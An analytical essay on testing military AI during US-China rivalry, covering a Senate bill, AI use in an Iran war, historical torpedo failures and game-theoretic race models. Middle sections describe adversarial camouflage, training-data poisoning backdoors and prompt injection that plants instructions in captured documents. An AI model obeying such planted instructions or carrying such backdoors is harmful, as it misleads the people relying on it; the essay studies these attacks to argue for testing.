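### The Senate's test criteria

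Congress could put the test rules into law, which would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also require the military to record the data and logic behind target selection and to give operators a way to stop the system.

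The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The members also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so they evidently thought the Pentagon could adopt AI widely and still test it properly.

They would also create a repository for incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they usually happen more often than accidents. Suppose a type of drone strikes an ambulance once in 1,000 flights, but turns towards one and then breaks off once in 50 flights. In 200 flights, engineers should expect about four near misses, while the chance of seeing no strike is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. If the near misses were recorded, the engineers could find the fault before it killed anyone.

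The committee's bill would give DOT&E a new duty covering autonomous weapons, but the office has half its old staff, and the President's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Without more testers, the office could end up doing little more than signing reports written by others.

Other provisions would change how the military tests rather than how much it tests. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a change to the "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for certain programmes. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a national register of test facilities and regional test hubs.

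The Senate's version stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On July 14 senators voted 50 to 46 to take it up (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), but they needed 60 votes. Democrats had blocked it because of the war in Iran. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026), and House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to it.

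In late October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The committee's test criteria are not binding unless both chambers agree on a text and it becomes law.

### AI in the Iran war and the school at Minab

The war that held up the bill was also a large trial of military AI. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS. Such models can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets.

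The number of strikes alone can't show how carefully people reviewed them. A thousand attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets months earlier.

Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike brought scrutiny to the military's use of such models. NOTUS describes it as a mistake and says the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

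The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June said responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official was talking about AI tools in general, not explaining what happened at Minab.

If the reports of outdated data are right, the software may not have malfunctioned. Software that works as intended can still present a school as a military target if its database contains an old label and nobody checks it.

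No published finding ties the strike to a skipped or shortened test, or to DOT&E's earlier loss of half its staff. The strike is also a poor example of what the new rules do, because Hegseth's strategy was only seven weeks old when the war began and Trump issued NSPM-11 three months after that.

If an old label was the cause, more tests of how well the software recognises buildings would probably not have helped. Testers would have needed to test the whole process by planting out-of-date entries among the targets and counting how many the officers caught at a wartime pace. If, for example, officers caught 90% of the bad entries with an hour per target but only 40% with five minutes, commanders would know how many more errors they would miss by going faster, and could demand fresh intelligence for any target near homes or schools.

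## The case that rivalry calls for more testing

If an out-of-date label put the school at Minab on a target list, it was probably an accident. In a war with China, someone might plant a false label on purpose. An enemy can look for the conditions that cause accidental failures and recreate them when a failure will do the most harm.

Suppose a certain pattern of netting makes an attack drone overlook a tank, and a tank happens to carry that netting on one flight in 10,000. Testers have only a 3% chance of encountering it in 300 flights, and a failure that rare hardly matters if it happens only by chance. But if Chinese engineers discover the pattern, they can put it on every tank. Every drone of that type runs the same software and so has the same blind spot. If 1,000 drones each had an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten would fail, and rarely more than 20. With the netting, all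 1,000 could fail on the first morning of an invasion.

This changes the calculation for fielding a system a year early. In the first invented example, early fielding gained 6 units and lost 5. Suppose skipping the tests leaves a chance $r$ that the enemy finds a flaw the tests would have caught and uses it to make the system worthless. The expected gain falls to $6(1-r)$, so early fielding is a net loss once $r$ exceeds one in six. Even if $r$ is only 10%, the expected gain drops to 5.4, and each further year the flaw goes unfixed takes away another 0.6.

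But rivalry also makes war more likely, which favours early fielding. If the monthly chance of war were 1% instead of 0.5%, the gain over the first year would be $12(1-r)$, and waiting would be better only if $r$ exceeded 58%. The case for more testing therefore depends on how easily an enemy can find and use flaws in the AI, and on whether testers can find them first.

### Disguises and decoys

Some serious weaknesses can be found with quick, simple tests. Hauptman's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about a system for spotting people, built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A squad of eight Marines worked out how to get past it in a day. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree, according to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security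 Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). The system detected none of them, though newer systems may well recognise such tricks.

More elaborate disguises use patterns that a computer has designed to confuse a detector, the software that marks each person or vehicle in a picture. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing to fool one detector, which then missed the wearer in 93% of computer-generated images. Seven other detectors, which the pattern was not designed for, missed the wearer in 40% to 96%. They also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them. They reported that it still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed, though the trial was small, with one person in one outfit.

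Other physical tests have been less successful. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed stickers for vehicle roofs to fool software that analyzes drone images taken from above. The stickers worked about 12% of the time in simulation. Printed stickers had no detectable effect, but the trial ruled out only success rates of 13.3% or higher, so they might work as well as the simulation predicted.

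Shrestha and colleagues also showed why such attacks are hard. When they designed a separate sticker for each of 24 known images, every sticker worked. A single sticker that had to suit every vehicle, height and position worked on only 42% of the same images. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the success rate fell with height, from 69% below 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres.

A single sticker design will therefore probably not hide all of an army's vehicles. Ordinary nets, smoke and dummy tanks are a more immediate worry and the easiest countermeasures to include in an operational test.

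### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also interfere with a system before deployment, for instance by slipping doctored examples into its training data. These can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to corrupt.

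Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They added 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

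A hundred doctored documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the doctored text made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The number of doctored examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

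A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger, so testers could ask it 3,000 ordinary questions and find nothing wrong. More questions of the same kind would hardly help. Testers would need different tests, such as checking where the training data came from and searching the finished model for hidden behaviour.

The study doesn't show that a hostile state could sabotage a military model this way. Producing gibberish is much simpler than, for example, leaving certain ships out of a report. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training companies do before releasing a model. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

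### Hidden instructions and copied models

Language models also do not reliably distinguish their instructions from the documents they read, because both arrive as text. If an intelligence office used a model to summarise captured papers, an enemy who expected this could plant a paper with an instruction to leave certain sites out of the summary. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no access to the training data or to the Pentagon's networks, only a document that the model is likely to read.

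All these attacks are easier to prepare with a copy of the target system. Adversarial attacks typically analyse a network's parameters, according to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues). A spy could steal the parameters, but an enemy can also make an approximate copy by distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) points out that this works even on closed commercial models, because the imitator needs only their outputs. In 2023 a Stanford team imitated much of a stronger model's behaviour for about $600.

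An approximate copy may not share all the original's flaws. Yan and colleagues designed a pattern to fool a detector called YOLOv8. It worked in 67% of images against YOLOv8 but in only 14% against the later YOLOv9. An enemy practising on the wrong copy could badly misjudge which attacks would work on the original. Elbaum sees distillation as a reason to move faster, and wants the Pentagon to have exclusive early access to new models and refine them quickly, with automated safety checks.

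### Chinese work on defeating enemy AI

Officers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have written about attacking enemy AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, writers in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* argued in May 2025 that the surest method is to attack an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at once. In a 2024 study, PLA researchers listed polluted data, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the options. Chinese military authors also worry that their own commanders will rely too heavily on machines.

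Civilian researchers also publish on the subject. Yan and colleagues, most of them at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, wrote that hiding soldiers from automatic detection has military value, and they matched their patterns to military colours such as jungle green. The paper is evidence of skill and interest, but academics in many countries publish similar work, and a printed shirt tested at a university would need much more development to become army equipment.

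Chinese companies sell some of the tools. Defense One lists camouflage that works against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Tencent and RealAI offer software that attacks models to find their weaknesses. They market it for defence, though the same skills are useful for attacking someone else's model. It isn't clear from what is on sale how much the PLA has bought.

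The best evidence about actual units comes from exercises. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys. This gave away that side's own gun positions, and it had lost more than half its firing units when the exercise controllers stopped the fight. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added fake targets to its training, so crews had to tell them from real ones.

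PLA units practise deceiving AI-assisted sensors. This doesn't show that the PLA has fielded equipment that can defeat a particular American system, and a decoy that fools Chinese software may not fool American software. But American testers don't need to prove that a decoy works before they put it on a range. Defense One recommends including real and fake targets in every major exercise and replacing one-off demonstrations with rigorous testing.

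### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo it had barely tested. The Mark 14 carried a secret magnetic exploder, designed to sense a ship's steel hull and go off underneath it, breaking its keel. In May 1926 engineers fitted the experimental exploder to two older torpedoes and fired them at an obsolete submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

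Matthews (2011) writes in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance declared the programme a success on the basis of two live shots, one of which failed. That result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, because torpedoes were expensive and scarce. It used practice warheads with an upward-facing camera, and counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. The Japanese navy fired many live torpedoes at target ships before the war, and its torpedoes worked.

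In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon, in the Philippines, American submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes and sank three ships. The torpedo had several faults, and each made the others harder to find. It ran about 10 feet (3 metres) too deep, so crews couldn't tell whether a torpedo had missed or its exploder had failed. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes through fishing nets, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes were running. By then crews had fired more than 800 in combat.

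When crews set the torpedoes to run shallower, many exploded too early. The magnetic exploder responded differently at different latitudes because the Earth's magnetic field varies. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered crews to switch it off. The torpedoes then had to explode on contact, but many failed to. A direct hit at a right angle bent the guides for the firing pins, so it was more likely to fail than a glancing one. Engineers fitted lighter parts, and the contact mechanism was reliable by October 1943.

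Cox puts the price of a torpedo at about $160,000 in modern money. At that price, twenty live test shots would have cost about $3.2 million, not counting target ships, while the 800 torpedoes fired before Lockwood's test cost about $128 million.

The Mark 14 is good evidence against relying on troops to find faults after fielding. Submarine captains complained within weeks, but the bureau's experts blamed the crews. Fixing the weapon took 21 months, according to Matthews. Engineers can update software much faster than they can rebuild torpedoes, but only once somebody accepts that there is a fault. The case provides little evidence about an enemy who hunts for flaws, because the Japanese did not discover and exploit the torpedo's faults. Lack of money and excessive secrecy, rather than haste, were the main reasons the Navy skipped the tests.

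### A proposal to build test capacity

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the Pentagon can move quickly and still test properly if it invests in the people and equipment to do so. Kane is a former government adviser, and Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They welcome the removal of old barriers as long overdue, but say the Barrier Removal Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Waiving tests does not give the Pentagon more engineers who know how to run them.

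Kane and Chaudhry cite Maven, the software that helped American commanders choose targets in Iran. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since, but no newer figures are public. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure the gap, and that DOT&E has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since Hegseth cut its staff.

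The proposal would make test capacity one of the Pentagon's leading AI projects, with the same monthly attention from senior officials as Swarm Forge or Agent Network. A single leader would control a budget, and officials would judge the project by how many engineers it had hired and cleared, how much computing power it had delivered and what data rights it had secured. If the project had not moved enough money to those needs within two years, Hegseth would ask Congress for dedicated funding.

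They also want to separate two checks that people easily confuse. The first determines whether a model would endanger the network it runs on. That approval can take 12 to 18 months, and they would give new models provisional approval and monitor them afterwards. The second determines whether the model does its job, how well and under what conditions. They would keep it independent and compulsory.

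Congress would pay for independent test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories. Staff would compare how well models and human analysts recognise targets in classified data. They would also try to fool each new version of a model, including with hidden instructions, and measure how carefully officers check its suggestions when working at a wartime pace.

This is a better answer to people who want speed than a general call for caution, because a standing team with its tests ready could start on the day a new model arrives. War on the Rocks (2025) had made a similar point the year before, under the heading "Fielding Faster Requires Faster Test Results". The plan's weakness is that testing capacity takes time to build. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance, too long for a unit that needs a system next month. The project's leader would also come from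 the responsible-AI office, which is already short-staffed. Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, and by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for both.

### Replies from people who want speed

Defenders of early fielding can reply that the enemy may not know the flaws either. This is a good reply for a secret drone that has never left American hands, though crews will lose some drones over enemy territory once fighting starts. It is much weaker for commercial models, because under Hegseth's 30-day rule the public release comes first, and Chinese engineers can start probing a new model before American troops have it. The exclusive early access that Elbaum proposes would help if American testers used the time to look for flaws.

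**Frequent updates can make a model harder to fool.** Hegseth was counting on this, and the poor result against YOLOv9 suggests that changing the model can defeat a carefully designed disguise. But updates can also introduce new flaws, and if an enemy holds back an attack method until the first day of a war, engineers won't know beforehand that they need to fix anything. Frequent updates work best alongside automated tests that engineers can repeat on every version.

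Testers often can't foresee a thinking opponent's moves with scripted tests, so they use red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, as the Marines did. The international experts in the CNAS dialogue agreed that military AI needs independent red teams and specific tests of attacks on its data and models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents computer-designed camouflage that defence organisations could use to test their own detectors.

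How much a red team helps depends on how many flaws a system has. Suppose it has 20 and the enemy has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the red team finds 15 and engineers fix them, the chance that the enemy finds at least one falls from 88% to 41%. If the system has 200 flaws and engineers fix 15, the enemy will almost certainly still find one. Image-recognition networks may well be closer to the second case. The tests would still be worth running, because a commander who knows that a drone is easy to fool can keep a second sensor or a human check.

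Finally, **China's systems are probably open to the same attacks**, since Chinese engineers use the same kinds of neural network. But being able to fool a Chinese drone wouldn't fix flaws in an American ship's defences, and both countries would be in danger if each cut corners. If Chinese engineers test lightly, the United States has more to gain by looking for the flaws they missed than by leaving similar flaws in its own weapons. Finding flaws in Chinese systems would take many of the same ranges, decoys and specialists as finding them in American ones.

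## The case that rivals who cut testing endanger each other

The crew of an American ship cannot control how Chinese engineers tested the drones circling it. If one of those drones mistakes the ship's sharp turn for an attack and fires, American sailors may die because those engineers skipped a test. Chinese sailors face the same risk from American drones.

People who worry that rivals endanger each other by cutting tests usually make two claims. The first is that accidents with one country's weapons can hurt the other. The second is that when one country cuts its tests, or seems to, its rival does the same. The first claim is much easier to establish, but on its own it mainly gives Americans a reason to want better testing in China. If the second is true, cutting American tests also makes Chinese testing worse.

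### Danzig and Scharre on shared danger

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that one country's AI accidents can endanger others. He accepted the military's reasons for seeking better technology than its enemies, but wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A strong military can deter attacks but not accidents, because nobody decides to have an accident. New weapons also spread quickly to other countries, whose safety standards Danzig expected to be lower and less well funded. AI systems that others release by accident, he wrote, "could become as much our problem as theirs". He wanted the United States to plan for such accidents and help its opponents avoid them.

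Paul Scharre argued in "Killer Apps", a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs, that falling behind in AI is less dangerous than believing there is a race, because that belief could "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems".

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre distinguished this danger from an arms race. Scholars usually keep that term for rivals who drive each other's military spending up abnormally fast. By one definition, normal growth is 4% to 5% a year and an arms race means more than 10%. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, far too little to qualify.

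In a safety race to the bottom, each country cuts safeguards because it expects the other to, and both end up with weapons that are more likely to fail. This differs from an arms race, in which both countries pile up weapons and may end up poorer without being any safer. A safety race can happen on a small budget and even in a slow bureaucracy. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, even though the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

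The National Security Commission on AI suspected that Russia and China tested less rigorously. In a passage Scharre quotes, it still advised stressing the need for rigorous testing and pointing out that unsafe systems could escalate a conflict by accident.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

None of this explains why a sensible government would give up safeguards it would rather keep. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled why teams racing to build the first powerful AI might do so. Such an AI would be far more consequential than an attack drone, but they wrote that the model could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

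In the model, $n$ teams race to build an AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For military AI, $c$ might stand for engineers, data and factories, and $s$ for how much of a full test programme the country completes.

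Start with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $s \times e$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

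$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The level of precautions, $s$, is capped at 1. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, each team takes half of the full precautions, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. Neither team can reach that payoff alone, because slowing down makes the other more likely to win.

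A team that knows its own capability $x$, but not its rivals', chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams cut safety the most.

If all competitors have full information, the leader's choice of safety level $s$ depends on its margin $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than $\Delta$ below the leader's, so its chance of success would be at most $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$ to the runner-up, where $e$ is the fraction by which it values the leader's success less than its own. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than $s = \Delta/e$ without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous.

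Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the total probability of disaster when teams know nothing, when each knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's:

$$P_{\text{nothing}} = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{\mu}{en} & \mu < en \\ 0 & \mu \ge en \end{cases}$$

$$P_{\text{own}} = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} & \mu < k \\ \dfrac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \mu \ge k \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } k = en-e+1$$

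$$P_{\text{everyone's}} = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \mu < e \\ 1-\dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \mu \ge e \end{cases}$$

Putting some numbers into the formulas gives these risks:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$, $\mu=2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
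| Five teams, $e=1$, $\mu=2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. A smaller $\mu$ raises it, because the teams' capabilities then vary less and cutting corners decides more races. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner of a crowded race is unlikely to be a weak team taking risks.

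The effect of information is more surprising: ignorance is safest in every row. This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to military technology and added luck. If $k_i$ and $k_j$ are two states' scores, state $i$ wins with probability

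$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A larger $m$ makes the race more decisive. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if $m = 1$ and 99% of the time if $m = 50$. When $m$ is small, luck matters a lot, so skipping precautions gains little and states mostly keep them. States that can see each other's progress are then safer than states that know only their own, because many find they are far apart and stop competing so hard. Seeing each other's progress makes states less safe only in very decisive races.

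Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Their version fits two armies better, since both will field their weapons. The change made the modelled race less safe, because each side's caution protects both sides but slows only the side that takes it. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the two are complete enemies, and each accounts for half of the overall safety, the level of precaution can fall by half.

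### When the side that is behind gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that states only sometimes take the biggest risks when they are neck and neck. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two rivals gradually learn about a technology, and each can use it now or wait until it understands it better. A country far behind gives up, while one that has caught up can be somewhat cautious. The dangerous country is less far behind, dreads losing, and has existing technology that might just be good enough to win.

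For example, suppose a country will certainly lose if it waits. If it fields a half-tested weapon now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing anyway. Count winning as 0, a disaster as $-1$ and losing as $-e$, where $e$ is how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Fielding the weapon then has an expected value of $-0.1 - 0.6e$, which is better than the $-e$ from waiting whenever $e$ is above 0.25. If the chance of winning were only 1% and the chance of disaster were still 10%, the country would field the weapon only if $e$ were above about 0.91.

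The country that is behind has more reason to gamble on less-tested AI. Nicolas Chaillan thought the United States was losing to China, which would make the United States more likely to gamble. Hegseth says it is ahead, which would give China more reason to do so. But the leader may also hurry, to finish the race before its rival causes an accident.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both sides always use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above that, the side that is behind can hold back. Cutting the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. This complicates the case for more testing, because a round of tests and repairs might make an unsafe weapon just safe enough to field. But tests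 also uncover unknown risks, and a country that finds a 25% risk where it expected 10% has a reason to wait.

### Three versions of the same choice

In a simpler example, the United States and China each decide whether to test a new weapon fully or cut the tests. If both test, each ends up with 10 units. If only one cuts, it fields its weapon first and gains 3 units, while the other loses 5. Falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps, which is plausible for countries that are already fairly secure. If both cut, neither gets ahead. A badly tested weapon also fails more often, which takes 3 units from the other country and 1, 4 or 6 from the country that fielded it, depending on the version of the example.

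The table gives the American result. China's is the mirror image.

| United States | China | Cheap failures (1) | Moderate failures (4) | Expensive failures (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests | Cuts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cuts | Tests | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If failures do little harm, the United States does better by cutting testing, whatever China does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if China keeps testing, and 6 instead of 2 if China cuts too. China reasons the same way, so both cut testing and get 6, when they could have had 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of dilemmas for testing language models, presents limits on autonomous weapons as one.

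With moderate failures, the United States should test if it expects China to test (a payoff of 10 rather than 9) and cut if it expects China to cut (3 rather than 2). This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, which is how *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices and how *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence. If $p$ is the chance that China tests, the expected payoff is $2 + 8p$ for testing and $3 + 6p$ for cutting, so the United States should test if $p$ is above one half. Mistaken beliefs alone can therefore lead both countries to cut. If each puts the chance that the other tests at 40%, both cut and get 3, although each would have tested if it had trusted the other to do so.

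When failures are severe, the United States does better by testing, whatever China does. It gets 10 rather than 7 if China tests, and 2 rather than 1 if China cuts its tests. China's cuts therefore do Americans a lot of harm, leaving them with 2 instead of 10, but give them no reason to cut their own tests.

The countries need not be in the same position. If failures do great harm to the United States but little to China, the United States tests, China cuts, and China comes out ahead by 12 to 2. Many advocates of speed fear something like this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence and finds a similar outcome, called "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. Yet if the United States also cut testing in the example, its result would fall from 2 to 1. China's would fall further,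 from 12 to 6, so the United States might gain in bargaining by threatening to cut, even though carrying out the threat would leave it worse off.

The 3 units of damage to the other country don't affect either country's choice, because China's failures do that damage to the United States whether or not the United States tests, and vice versa. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "cancellation effect" in a race to build human-level AI: the size of a shared catastrophe didn't affect whether a player deployed or waited, but private liability could deter unsafe deployment. If each country in the example had to pay for the damage it does to the other, it would lose 4 instead of 1 from its own failures, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

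The risk of a shared disaster can deter people from racing if they can prevent it by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI. The risk grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce the risk to itself by pausing. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think this may also apply to the United States and China. They found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Armies hide a great deal, so restraint is probably even harder for them.

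Which version applies depends mainly on how much a country gains by being early, how much it loses by being late, and how much its own failures harm it. Enemies who hunt for flaws make early fielding less valuable and missed flaws more harmful, so testing is the better choice in more cases. In a stag hunt, each country's best choice also depends on what it believes about the other's testing. In the other two versions, better intelligence about Chinese testing would not change what the United States ought to do.

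### Who pays when military AI fails

Many equipment failures harm the army that uses the equipment. If an attack drone drains its battery circling a decoy, the infantry who launched it have no support. If an air defence system misreads a radar return, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft. Scharre accepts that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment. These reasons weaken the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, which may not hold at all for a lot of battlefield equipment.

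However, armies are used to accidents. According to Scharre, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The people who cut tests also rarely suffer the consequences. A programme manager gets credit for meeting a deadline this year, and soldiers may not discover a missed fault until a war begins. The manager can then act as if the harm were 1 even if the real harm to the army is 6.

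A race can continue even if each country bears the harm from its own accidents. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe tried a version of their model in which a disaster mostly harms the country that caused it, and their main results held. In the simple example, too, if failures caused by reduced testing did no harm to the other country, both sides would still cut their tests and end up with 9 each instead of 10.

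Other failures harm people who had no say in the testing. If a drone strikes an ambulance, the victims are civilians, often in a third country. Criminals have stolen the American government's cyberweapons and used them against others. Software that analyses intelligence might wrongly predict an attack and recommend striking first.

The risk of false warnings adds up across countries. To use invented numbers, suppose that well-tested warning software has a 1% chance of raising a dangerous false alarm each year, and badly tested software has a 5% chance. If both countries test well, the chance of at least one such alarm in ten years is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. It rises to 46% if only China tests badly, and to 64% if both do. Even an American who is sure that China tests badly should still want American software tested well, because in this example copying China would raise the risk from 46%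 to 64%.

A war started by a false alarm would also be terrible for the country whose software raised the alarm, so a clear-headed government would test such software thoroughly whatever its rivals did. But the risk in any one year is small and hard to estimate, while a deadline is definite, so a government may still cut testing to meet one. The argument that rivals endanger each other by cutting testing is strongest for warning software and for armed systems that patrol near another country's forces in peacetime, since their mistakes could start a war, and weak for a logistics program whose worst failure is sending the wrong spare parts.

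### Has one side's haste caused the other's?

The most direct test so far of whether one side's cuts to safety lead its rival to cut too is a laboratory game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

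The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took about as many risks with a maximum of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they did. In further analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were nearly twice as high in the fullest analyses, which covered 338 people. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

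This would be expected if one rival's haste makes the other hurry, and it happened even though each player bore the risk alone. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions failed, so the result needs to be replicated. The players also chose between just two buttons, whereas a defence ministry has lawyers, generals and a testing office that may all disagree. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports something similar from role-playing exercises, in which racing led technology firms to ignore or minimise safety. But people playing a game about a race may simply act as they think racers should.

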